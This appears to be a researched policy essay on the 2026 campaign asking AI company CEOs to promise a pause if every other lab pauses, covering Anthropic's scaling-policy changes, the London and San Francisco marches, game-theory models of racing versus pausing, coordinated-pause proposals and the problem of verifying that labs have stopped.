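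Much depends on what "highly capable" means, and Williams and Freund call it a very high bar. In version 3.0, the working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Anthropic has since revised this test twice. In April it explained that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, which would be easier to double.

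Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, gives a worked example of doubling the rate of progress. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, which is 81-fold growth. A model also meets the test if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The doubling test is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other things slow it down, so that the overall rate of progress stays the same. Anthropic could therefore get a lot of research out of its models and still owe no delay under the first two commitments.

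The three situations did not change between February and July. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic added a reminder that it might also pause in other circumstances. By July, Anthropic said in the appendix's introduction that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. This is more favorable to pausing than the February text, but it commits Anthropic only to considering a pause. Anthropic called the April edits minor and said they did not significantly change the substance.

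Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know whether one of the situations applies and will have to use its best judgement. A CEO who made the pledge would have the same difficulty.

### Was the promise dropped "quietly"?

The organisers describe accurately what Anthropic gave up, but they are mostly wrong that it did so "quietly". The company published the new policy on the day it took effect, with a post giving its reasons. Karnofsky called the move away from implied promises to pause the biggest change in the new version. An executive discussed it with TIME, and the next day Semafor opened its report with the news that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause.

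The organisers' account has a little support. In its public log, Anthropic described version 3.0 as a "comprehensive rewrite" and mentioned the new roadmaps and risk reports, but not the pause. Someone who read only that entry would have thought the policy had grown. The announcement also came in a week when most news about Anthropic concerned its dispute with the Pentagon. Two days later, Amodei said the company could not comply with a Defense Department request, and officials suggested labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. The dispute probably drew attention away from the RSP, though that isn't evidence that Anthropic timed the release for that reason. Readers of Trazzi's announcement of the march also argued over the word, and one pointed to Karnofsky's post.

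A better complaint is about the preceding years, when, as Williams and Freund note, many people took the promise to be binding despite its escape clause and Anthropic failed to correct them. Anthropic benefited from a reputation for having constrained itself, then removed that constraint in 2026 to prepare for a situation that, by its own account, had not yet arisen. This history is a reason to doubt promises from CEOs, including the one the marchers wanted.

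### The London march

Four days after the rewrite, on 28 February, more than 300 people by the organisers' count marched through London from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta. PauseAI's British branch organised the march with others, including a new group called Pull the Plug. PauseAI (2026) described it as the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, before Trazzi's campaign began, and took the name from that spring's open letter. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, is now PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Fortune (2026).

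The London marchers wanted the CEOs of leading AI companies to publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international regulation. This demand was similar to the San Francisco one but vaguer, because a CEO could support a pause without saying what their own company would do, while Trazzi's group wanted a commitment to act. The marchers also had demands for the British government, which had promised to make AI safety a priority but, they said, had not even held a consultation on a new law.

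Pull the Plug campaigns mostly on harm from today's AI products, including harm to children, and the speakers included people who said that AI systems had affected their lives. The coalition's concerns therefore went beyond the demand for a pledge to pause, and some of those present may have cared little about frontier models. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said that if the companies building the most advanced systems don't know how to make them safe, a pause is "the only sensible option". The march ended with a gathering modelled on a citizens' assembly.

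### Why Hassabis was not on the route

Both groups treated Hassabis as having already answered the demand. PauseAI wrote that he "would support a pause in principle" and called on the other CEOs to do the same. Stop The AI Race went further in the earlier draft of the San Francisco event page, writing that "Demis has taken the first step" and that it was now Musk, Altman and Amodei's turn. The final page described a conditional pause as the main request of the September protest at Google DeepMind and presented Hassabis's words in Davos as the reply.

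This made tactical sense because the campaign could point to one CEO who had said yes and ask the others why they hadn't, and none of them would have to worry about being first. But his answer in Davos was an opinion, not a commitment by Google. By leaving him off the route, the organisers held him to a lower standard than the three CEOs they marched on, whom they asked to commit publicly. They also gave up the chance to press him while his answer was still recent.

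### The march of 21 March

The organisers planned a four-hour march across San Francisco, starting at noon outside Anthropic's building on Howard Street, where Reichstadter had set up his folding chair the previous September. After speeches there, the marchers would go south to OpenAI in Mission Bay for more speeches at 2:15, then west to xAI's office on 18th Street for a few more at 3:30, and finish in Dolores Park. On the event page, the organisers promised that the march would be peaceful and nonviolent.

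The speakers included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Krueger of the group Evitable, and Will Fithian, a professor at Berkeley. Soares had co-written a 2025 book arguing that if anyone builds superhuman AI with methods like today's, everyone will die. Krueger, a computer scientist, also believes that AI could cause human extinction, and he had attended a protest outside OpenAI earlier that month, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. Both men think the danger comes from the technology itself, whoever builds it. For someone with that view, a promise that takes effect only when every lab stops falls far short of what is needed, but it is attractive because a CEO might agree to make it.

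Reporters mostly quoted Trazzi, who repeated his argument about AI that can automate AI research. One marcher gave a looser version of the message in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* (2026), writing that the CEOs should be saying loudly and publicly that AI is moving too fast, that they want to stop, and that if governments can solve the coordination problem, "we are SO THERE!" That would be a plea for governments to act first, and Amodei had come fairly close to making it in Davos. The official demand was for a pledge that a CEO could make without waiting for a government.

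Trazzi had announced a coalition with people from PauseAI, Humans First and QuitGPT, which campaigns against using ChatGPT. Some of the anger at OpenAI that month had little to do with extinction. At the earlier protest, Platformer found people who felt betrayed that OpenAI had accepted a Pentagon contract after the government punished Anthropic for refusing one. Reichstadter, whose hunger strike outside Anthropic had lasted 30 days according to Futurism, also marched. During the strike he had wanted Anthropic to stop whatever the other companies did, a much stronger demand than the marchers were making. The signs ranged from "Your safety plan will fail" to "Stop the race it's paws-ible".

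Nobody seems to have made an independent count of the crowd. Two days beforehand, Trazzi expected about 140 people. The event page lists 189 people as having gone, but that figure counts registrations. Campbell, reporting for the local station ABC7, saw "dozens" outside Anthropic, while Trazzi wrote the next day that nearly 200 had marched, a figure that exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* (2026) repeated. *Reflections*, a marcher's account, describes celebrating afterwards with about fifty others from the march. These numbers don't really conflict, since people join and leave a long march, and "dozens" can mean well over a hundred. Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history, which is plausible because earlier ones were small. It was smaller than the London march, if the organisers of both counted in the same way.

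Just before the march, the White House had released a framework for national AI legislation, which took up much of Campbell's report. President Trump wanted Congress to protect children better while limiting AI companies' liability. He had already signed an order meant to stop states from writing their own AI laws, and a federal pause looked unlikely that weekend.

### How the companies responded

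Amodei, Altman and Musk did not publicly answer the question that day, and no answer from any of them is on record for the following weeks. Before the march, none of the three companies had responded publicly to the plan, according to San Francisco Download's *Stop the AI Race Rally Targets Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (2026), a rewrite of a story from the local site SFist. Campbell and exchange4media carried no company statement, refusal to comment or staff remark. Neither reported having asked for comment, so the companies may have been silent partly because reporters did not ask them.

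San Francisco Download had predicted that the industry would give the march little formal attention. It also objected, as a CEO could have, that getting Chinese companies to join would take more international coordination than exists, and complained that the organisers had not addressed this directly. The complaint is only half fair, because the condition already covered Chinese companies, so a CEO who agreed would not have to pause until they had. But the organisers did not explain how anyone would get those companies to pause, and without a way to do that the promise might never take effect.

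Two documents from the following weeks touch on pausing, but neither answers the marchers' question of when Anthropic would do it. On 2 April, twelve days after the march, Anthropic added its reminder that it was free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It already had that freedom, since no law requires a company to train its next model. Anthropic credited readers who had found the February wording unclear and did not mention the protest.

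The other document is Altman's list of principles of 26 April. Under resilience, he wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". Read plainly, this means OpenAI expects to stop at some point and wait, together with its competitors, until a problem is solved. That is closer to the pledge than the charter clause, because nobody continues towards AGI in the meantime. But it is a forecast, and Altman did not say what would start such a period, whether OpenAI would wait if others did not, or whether it would stop if all of them did.

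In April, in the same incident as an attack on Altman, a man tried to break the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Fortune reported that the suspect had been active on PauseAI's online chat server. PauseAI and Stop AI, a separate group that wants to end the industry, condemned the violence and said he had never been a member. Anthropic made a conditional statement of its own in June.

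## Why a promise to pause if others pause could work, and when it fails

A CEO who agreed to the marchers' demand would be making a promise about a situation that does not exist yet. Simple arithmetic from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, shows what the promise could change. The effect depends heavily on what a lab would want to do if its rivals stopped.

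### Two labs that would each rather race

Suppose there are only two labs, A and B, and each must either pause or race. Each lab scores the possible outcomes by how much it would like them, taking into account profit, prestige and the danger of catastrophe. The scores below are invented, and A's comes first in each pair.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

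These scores make a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing.

Promising to pause whatever B does would not help A, because B would race and get 4 while A would get 0. This is the unilateral pause that the labs say they cannot risk.

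Now let A make the pledge instead, and assume for the moment that the pledge is binding and that somebody can check perfectly whether B has paused. If B makes no promise and keeps racing, A races too and gets 1, which is what it would have got anyway. If B makes the same pledge and both labs carry it out, A gets 3. The pledge therefore never leaves A worse off than the race it is already in, and it leaves A better off if B pledges as well. (A would lose by it only if B had been going to pause regardless, and with these scores B would not do that.)

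One binding pledge is enough. Once A has to copy whatever B does, B can no longer get 4 by racing alone. B can pause and get 3 or race and get 1, so it pauses. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey of research on cooperation, states more generally that a conditional commitment can overcome a prisoner's dilemma but an unconditional one cannot. It also warns that conditional promises by one party are typically much harder to construct, probably because people have to bind themselves to more complicated behaviour.

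A CEO's post on social media isn't a binding commitment. If A can break its word without consequences, B takes a risk by pausing first, because A can continue and get 4 while B gets 0. The good result above depends on enforcement and inspection, and the March demand provided for neither.

### What happens if a lab can cheat

Suppose both labs have pledged and paused, but either could keep training in secret. The other lab catches a cheater with probability *q*, and then both go back to racing and get 1 each. If nobody catches the cheater, it gets 4. On average, cheating is worth 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*. Honesty is worth 3, so it is at least as good as cheating only if *q* is at least 1/3.

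How reliably inspectors must catch cheaters depends on how tempting it is to race alone. If racing alone is worth *T*, pausing together *R* and racing together *P*, inspectors need to catch a cheater with a probability of at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). If *T* rises from 4 to 10 and the other scores stay the same, the required probability rises from 33% to 78%. A lab might well put a high value on racing alone if it thought a few months of secret work would give it AI that could automate its research, so inspections would need to be most reliable at that point.

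The possibility of cheating also means that pledging can leave an honest lab worse off. If its rival cheats, the lab gets 1 if the cheating is discovered and 0 if it isn't, an average of *q*, whereas it would have got 1 by racing. With *q* at 1/3, A still does better by pledging unless it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that B will cheat. The threshold is this high because being left behind (0) is assumed to be only slightly worse than racing (1). If being left behind scores −5, the threshold falls to one in three. Some of the disagreement about the pledge is about how bad being left behind would be. Someone who thinks that falling behind a Chinese lab would be a disaster for the United States will want far more certainty before stopping than someone who thinks that an American company that fell behind would lose some customers.

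The timing of detection matters too. The calculation assumes that A and B race on equal terms once A catches B cheating, but B may already have a lead that A cannot close. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two competing firms that can each change their speed of development at any moment. In the model, restraint is harder to sustain when a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before it deploys them, because a firm that speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

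### Two labs that would rather stop together

The scores could also look like this:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here, by contrast, a lab that is sure its rival has stopped would rather stop too (4) than win alone (3), perhaps because its managers think winning isn't worth much if they might lose control of the winning system. Pausing alone is still the worst result. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate, but only if confident enough that the others will.

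Pausing is at least as good for A as racing if A thinks the probability *p* that B will pause is 2/3 or more. This is because pausing is worth 4*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. If each lab thinks there is an even chance that the other will pause, both race, even though each would prefer that both pause.

In this game, a public statement can persuade a lab to pause even if there is no penalty for breaking it. Suppose B's CEO says B would pause, and A's estimate of the chance that B will pause rises from 50% to 80%. Pausing is now worth 3.2 to A and racing 2.8, so A pauses. Once both have paused, neither gains by cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same statement by itself would not change A's decision, because A would race even if it were certain that B would pause.

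Even so, a promise to pause doesn't reliably show that a CEO intends to pause. B would like A to pause whether B plans to pause or race, because if B races, it gets 3 when A pauses and only 2 when A races too. A CEO who meant to race would therefore also have a reason to promise a pause.

### Which game are the labs playing?

On 30 July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called the labs' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", because a shared slowdown might make AI safer, but a lab or country that slowed down alone could be beaten. That description fits an assurance game equally well, since pausing alone is a lab's worst outcome in both games. Which game the labs are in depends on what a lab would do if all the others had already paused.

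The marchers in effect asked each CEO whether they would pause if every other lab did. A CEO who would carry on alone is in a prisoner's dilemma and would honestly have to answer no. A CEO who only fears being the only one to stop can honestly answer yes, which makes it easier for the others to stop. The answers would be useful even if no pause followed. If most CEOs sincerely said yes, the main job would be to build trust, but if most said no, a pause would require at least inspections and penalties.

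David Krueger, who spoke at the March rally, thinks the CEOs want to stop. He told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that the CEOs are scared of what they are a few years from building and want something to step in and defuse the race, but generally don't believe this is possible. If he is right, they are in an assurance game with *p* stuck well below the threshold. But he is guessing at their motives, and CEOs have obvious reasons to sound more reluctant than they are.

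Formal models suggest that whether the promise could work depends on how bad the labs expect a catastrophe to be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts. If the countries think the loss from a catastrophe would be small compared with the gain from winning, a race is the only stable outcome (the prisoner's dilemma is one such case). If they think the loss would be larger, both prefer a mutual pause but each worries that the other will race, as in the assurance game. If they think it would be large enough, each would pause whatever the other did.

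The outcome can also be lopsided, with the leader pausing and the country behind it taking the opportunity to race. Roussel and colleagues found that the race dominates when two sides are nearly level, because cutting corners is then most likely to decide who wins. This isn't encouraging for labs that keep overtaking one another. However, the model is about governments, and company managers may weigh winning against catastrophe quite differently.

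Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to the labs' situation because its players are two companies that care only about profit. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms race if this risk is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer stable and they hold back. At intermediate levels of risk, they could settle into either.

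Suppose that racing together would raise each firm's profits by 10% a year, and keeping pace with safety research would raise them by 5%. Their formulas imply that both firms are then better off with the slower pace if racing carries an effective disaster risk of more than 5% a year. They still might not slow down, since each firm might want to pull ahead while the other holds back. But executives who believe the risk is large don't need to be altruists to want a slower race.

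The pledge would probably matter most in the middle range, where the firms' expectations of each other decide what happens. Restraint in the model is a form of pacing, in which a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader may stop and wait. The pledge would instead require both firms to stop at the same time, and the one behind may not like having its position frozen. In the model, stopping also doesn't end the danger at once, since a system that is already ahead of safety research remains risky until the research catches up.

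### What does "the same" mean?

So far we have assumed that the labs can react to each other without a problem over who moves first. The wording of the demand doesn't settle who has to. A CEO would commit to pausing if every other lab "does the same", which could mean either pausing or making the same commitment.

Suppose every CEO promises to pause once every other lab has actually paused, and intends to keep that promise. The next morning, all the labs are still training. Anthropic's managers see that OpenAI has not stopped, so their promise does not yet require them to stop, and OpenAI's managers see the same about Anthropic. The labs can carry on like this for years without breaking their word. They would also be keeping their word if they had all paused, but nothing in the promises would make them switch from training to pausing.

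If "the same" means making the commitment, the problem disappears. When the last CEO promises, the condition is met for everyone, and every lab has to stop. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* notes that a set of one-sided conditional promises can be equivalent to a joint unconditional commitment, and this is one way that can happen. But each lab would then be stopping on the basis of its rivals' promises alone. Trazzi's version of the demand, in which the other labs must "credibly" do the same, suggests that he wanted more than promises.

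A start date would let the labs pause together, so that none has to stop first. For example, the CEOs could agree that once every lab on a list has signed, all of them will stop their training runs at noon on the first Monday of the following month. Inspectors would report by that Friday, and any lab could resume if another was still training. If the inspectors are good, no lab risks pausing alone for much more than a week. The wording from the 2025 hunger strike, in which DeepMind would halt "if all the other major AI companies agree to do so", is slightly better than the March wording because an agreement would presumably include a date.

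Even if every CEO in the industry agreed to the March demand tomorrow, someone would still have to negotiate the terms that would make any company stop. Campaigners might reasonably reply that a slogan isn't a contract and that lawyers could settle the details later.

### From two labs to six

The condition also gets harder to meet as it covers more labs. If six labs each had an independent 90% chance of making the pledge, the chance that all six would make it is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. With ten labs, it is about 35%. For a 90% chance that all six pledge, each lab would have to be more than 98% likely to do so.

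In reality the CEOs' decisions would not be independent. The sixth CEO would face a lot of pressure after five others had promised, and if the labs always moved together, the chance of all six promising would be 90%, the same as for any one CEO. But if one CEO is determined to refuse, it doesn't matter how willing the other five are.

The pause would be more likely to happen if it began once five of the six labs had pledged. If each lab is 90% likely to pledge, the chance that at least five do is 89%. But this rule would bring back the temptation that the pledge was meant to remove. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab would most like to keep racing while the other five pause. If the pledge requires all six, a lab that stays out gains nothing, because nobody pauses. The organisers therefore can't make the promise less fragile by relaxing the unanimity requirement without also making it less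 safe to give.

A single developer that doesn't take part might also be enough to cause severe harm, as Alaga and Schuett warned in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper about how labs might stop together.

An older model gives some support to an incomplete pause. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety precautions. The team with the highest score wins, and the fewer precautions it has taken, the more likely a disaster. The model also includes enmity between teams, which ranges from not minding who wins to considering a rival's success no better than a disaster.

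When capabilities in the model vary between 0 and 1, no team knows its own or any other team's capability, and enmity is at its maximum, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. At half the enmity, it falls to zero with two teams and 60% with five. This suggests the world might be a good deal safer if three of five labs stopped, a benefit the pledge gives up by waiting for everyone. But every team in the model chooses its precautions in the same way, so the model leaves out the situation in the labs' usual argument, where the careful labs stop and the reckless ones continue.

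Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk rises when the teams know each other's capabilities, from 50% to 67% in the two-team case. Fudenberg and Koh found nearly the opposite, that openness about internal capabilities helps firms hold back. The difference seems to depend on whether the players can respond to what they learn. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions only once, so they mainly learn how close the competition is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch and react, and secrecy protects a firm that stops holding back. If so, letting labs see one another's work helps them keep a deal they have already made, but could make competition fiercer if they have none.

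### Promises with a trigger

An assurance contract is a promise that binds only once enough others have made it too. In crowdfunding, for example, people pledge money to a project, and the website charges their cards only if the total reaches a target by a deadline. People can therefore pledge early without risking their money on a project that falls short of its target.

The pledge has the same appeal, but it lacks most of the parts that make crowdfunding work. It has no deadline, no agreed list of participants, and no equivalent of the stored card number, which lets the website charge backers without asking them again once a project reaches its target. A lab would have to carry out its own pause, after learning that its rivals were about to lose time.

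Alaga and Schuett's scheme has a much clearer trigger. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws in software or helping to design biological weapons. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models. Once notified, the other developers do the same with their own similar models. They all investigate, add protections and resume only when they meet a safety standard. The scheme also requires less than the pledge, because developers pause only when somebody has found a danger and they continue work on unrelated models.

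Alaga and Schuett described four versions of a joint pause. Labs could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with each other, all hire the same auditor, or be required by law to pause. Alaga and Schuett would "strictly prefer" any of the others to the voluntary version, which has no reliable way to make labs comply. They thought a shared auditor was the most promising compromise between what would be good and what was likely to happen. The March demand is closest to the voluntary version, although the organisers' earlier draft included independent auditors, which made it somewhat closer to the shared-auditor version.

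A lab could choose to break a contract and pay the penalty, and a contract between competitors to stop developing products might violate American or European antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett didn't offer a legal opinion but considered antitrust one of the main obstacles. They suggested that labs might avoid it by each signing a separate agreement with a third party, such as an industry body. A promise that each CEO makes independently also looks safer than a contract, because the CEOs aren't making an agreement with each other, but negotiating a start date would raise the antitrust question again.

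Labs can also game a trigger based on danger. A lab that runs its own tests can design them so that its models pass. Alaga and Schuett also noted that a lab that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause in order to catch up. The pledge is harder to game because a lab can only bring about a pause by pausing itself.

### A pledge by researchers

The labs' researchers could also stop the work. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a forum post from May 2026, proposed that each researcher pledge to stop working on advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of each frontier lab signed the same statement. The post left both numbers open and proposed surveying researchers first to find out whether they would sign any version.

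This is a proper assurance contract. Its wording makes clear that signatures trigger it, so nobody has to wait for anybody else to stop. Signers would give their real names and prove where they work, but the names would stay secret until the threshold was met. A website would show how many people had signed at each lab, without naming the labs, so signers could see the threshold approaching and make plans. Stopping could mean taking a holiday or unpaid leave, or coming to work and refusing to do anything except safety research.

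The suggested labs were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Each lab must meet the threshold separately, so this proposal also has the unanimity problem, because one lab with too few signers would block everyone. The proposer asked whether a version without the Chinese labs would be worth having. Researchers at those labs might lose their jobs and also face government scrutiny.

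Individuals also have more to lose than their employers do. A CEO who pauses along with every other CEO keeps the company and the job, but a researcher who walks out against a manager's wishes may be fired. A researcher on an H-1B work visa would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The proposer had no real way to check that someone works at a lab without any risk of the employer finding out.

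One reader objected that progress might depend more on computing power than on researchers, so a walkout would not slow it much. The proposer thought that the labs still needed their researchers but agreed that this might not last. This is a serious difficulty because the campaigners worry most about AI that does AI research, and the more of the research it does, the less a strike by human researchers would achieve. The same reader estimated that the less trustworthy labs were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to join. A shorter pause might need fewer of the trailing labs.

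The mechanism is better designed than the CEO pledge but requires far more of its signatories. Its proposer could not organise it and offered the idea to anyone who wanted to take it up. The July statement by AI company employees was much easier to sign because, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* pointed out, it did not call for anyone to pause or slow down at that time.

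### Is the promise too easy to make?

The most common objection to the CEO pledge is that CEOs give up nothing by making it. Robert Wright, quoted in New Savanna, called Hassabis's answer in Davos "a pretty easy thing to say", given how unlikely the other companies were to agree. During the hunger strike, Mikhail Samin had told Trazzi he thought it very unlikely that all the other big companies would stop unless the US government made them, so a promise from DeepMind might usefully communicate its position but would have no effect as a commitment.

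Both men are probably right about the odds. But labs in a prisoner's dilemma need this kind of promise, which one lab can make first because it gives up nothing unless the others join. People also expect nobody to pause partly because nobody has promised to. If six CEOs each keep quiet because they think the other five would never agree, an outsider can't tell whether they are right about each other.

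A stronger version of the objection is that the promise may tell others little about whether a CEO would actually pause. A CEO who would never pause can still make it, confident that the other labs will never all pause. In the assurance game described earlier, A needs to be at least two-thirds sure that B will pause. Suppose A starts at 50%. If a sincere CEO would make the promise nine times out of ten and an insincere one six times out of ten, hearing it should raise A's estimate only to 60%, and A keeps racing. If an insincere CEO would make it only three times out of ten, A's estimate rises to 75% and A pauses. The promise is therefore useful to the extent that insincere CEOs are reluctant to make it.

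The March version of the pledge is not very uncomfortable for CEOs to make. A version with a list of labs, a start date and a right for inspectors to enter the data centres would be more uncomfortable, because they would have to act fairly soon. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) modelled a race between AI developers and found that voluntary commitments led to good results for society when other developers or an institution punished those who broke them. The only penalty for breaking the pledge is embarrassment, which Anthropic had already withstood when it dropped a written commitment to pause less than a month before the march.

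The objection that the pledge is too easy doesn't explain why Amodei, Altman and Musk stayed silent. If the promise had no drawbacks, they could have made it on 21 March, received good publicity and gone back to work. They may have ignored the march because they ignore most marches. Or perhaps the promise does have drawbacks. Investors might ask what it meant for their money, and reporters would certainly ask about China and inspections. It is also possible that one or more of the three would not stop.

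Trazzi replied to Samin that Hassabis could reasonably grant the request. Another participant in their discussion thought the request was clever because DeepMind could agree to it without giving anything up, and the movement for a pause would get a lot of publicity.

### How the campaign thinks the demand helps

Before the July march, Trazzi explained how he thought protesting now could lead to a pause or a treaty. He was replying to Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts who had argued for pausing as soon as possible. He said the protests help in four ways. They bring together groups that already campaign on other issues, including a healthcare workers' union. They get AI into the newspapers, which makes it matter more to politicians. They push the labs to make conditional statements about pausing. And they put the idea of a pause in front of the public, so that CEOs can't avoid it.

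None of these requires every other lab to pause, so this is a fairly good reply to Wright and Samin. The pledge may work as a campaign even if it never binds the labs. Trazzi's evidence for the last point was Emily Chang's question to Hassabis in Davos. He also partly credited the March protest for later statements by Anthropic and OpenAI. In OpenAI's case, he said he had reasons he could not yet make public, so nobody else can evaluate them.

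The theory is weakest at explaining how statements would lead to an actual halt. Media attention and coalitions can make politicians act, but then the politicians bring about the pause, and the CEOs' promises have only helped start the conversation. Trazzi would probably accept that. Readers of his reply complained that it didn't say what a pause would cover or how it would end. One thought a pause had no chance without a framework for which conditions trigger which actions.

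In *An easy coordination problem?*, published in April, two and a half weeks after the rally, Grace (2026) questioned the premise that coordination is so difficult. She asked what exactly was stopping Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei. She suggested that if the four talked it over and decided they wanted to pause together, it would happen, and they would work out how to check on each other. She admitted that one of the people they would need was the leader of China, but asked whether they had tried to reach him. "I don't feel like they are bringing their A game to this," she wrote, noting that one of the four had been on a world champion team at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances.

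Grace mostly asks questions in her post, and some of them have answers. Governments may see AI as a military matter on which company executives have no authority to bargain, and four talented CEOs can each want a deal and still not trust one another. But she has a point, because Wright and Samin treat the chance of a general pause as something for the CEOs to forecast, when the CEOs are among the few people who could change it. The four could start by publicly telling each other what they would do.

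### Asking the CEOs to lobby instead

Samin said that only governments could stop everyone, and asked Trazzi why he didn't instead demand that Hassabis ask the government to do it, perhaps on condition that China agreed to stop its own companies. A law would bind the labs that refused to promise, avoid the antitrust problem, and come with inspectors and penalties. In the games above, it would change the scores so that a lab no longer gained by racing while the others paused.

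Lobbying, however, is at least as easy to do insincerely. A CEO can ask for a law that Congress is unlikely to pass and keep training in the meantime. In July, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials, Axios reported, but this did not require OpenAI to change anything. By mid-September, Trazzi was complaining that Altman and Amodei had both called for the government to help pace frontier AI development and that the government had yet to respond. Wright's objection applies here with little change, because government action is pretty easy to ask for.

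A promise is also easier for outsiders to check than lobbying. If all the other labs stopped, anyone could see whether the CEO kept the promise. It is much harder to tell whether a CEO has lobbied sincerely, or whether the company's lobbyists were asking for the same thing in private.

The campaign can ask CEOs both to make the pledge and to support a law requiring every lab to pause, and a CEO's answer to each request helps test their answer to the other. Such a law would meet the pledge's condition that every other lab pauses. A CEO who sincerely wanted the law would therefore have little reason to refuse the pledge, except doubt that rivals would keep a promise as they would obey a law. But a CEO who was asking the government only for a slower pace could consistently refuse the pledge.

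## What it would take to know that every other lab had paused

Suppose a CEO has made the pledge and then hears that every other lab has stopped. Before halting the company's own work, the CEO would have to decide which companies count, what they must have stopped doing, and how to check that they have. The company's lawyers would also want to know whether the halt was legal.

### Which companies count

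There are more labs to check than the four on the March event page. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, listed the leading American AI companies it thought the government should consult about the risks of automated research. It named those four plus Meta and two start-ups, SSI and Thinking Machines. Adding DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of the best-known Chinese developers, makes ten.

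Some developers, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can download such a model and train it further. If DeepSeek paused, a start-up or a university group could keep training its latest model, and it isn't obvious whether either would then count as a lab.

A list of labs would also go out of date. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models are about eight months behind the best American ones. The leading labs might reasonably leave a developer that far behind off the list, but it would eventually catch up if they paused.

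New competitors could also appear. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a country outside an agreement that buys enough chips to match its members. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took around four months, so Finke recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice. Companies that made the pledge would need something similar, such as a list of competitors that they review every few months, or a rule that automatically counts any developer with more than a certain amount of computing power.

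"Every other lab" also seems to leave out governments. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) worries about three kinds of potential cheaters: secret state projects, established companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and academics or small groups with few resources. A state could take over a paused company's chips and hire its researchers, and the company could still truthfully report that it had stopped.

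### What each lab would have to stop

The organisers asked for a halt to development, which a lab could interpret in at least four ways.

| What the pause covers | What a lab could still do | What outsiders would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Releases of new models | Train stronger models and use them internally | Product announcements |
| New training runs above a certain size | Train existing models further, test new methods on a small scale, use AI for research | Large data centres |
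| All training | Have existing models work out better methods to use after the pause | Nearly every cluster of AI chips |
| All research on capabilities | Serve customers and study safety | Code, research plans, and what staff and AI systems are working on |

The second interpretation is probably the most natural, and a lab could improve its models a great deal under it. A lab whose CEO has promised not to start any training run larger than its biggest so far could keep selling its current model and keep training it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Each round of this training could stay well below the limit. Meanwhile, thousands of copies of the model could look for more efficient training methods, designing experiments and writing the code for them. Many such experiments need very few chips. Scher cites a finding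 that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips to develop.

A year into the pause, the lab starts a new run of exactly the permitted size. If its methods have become three times as efficient, the yearly rate in Anthropic's worked example, the new model will be as good as one from a run three times as large before the pause. After two years at that rate, a run of the permitted size would match one nine times as large, and the CEO would still have kept the promise as worded. Finke assumes a limit of this kind and writes that it "will not pause AI development", because data and algorithms would keep getting better.

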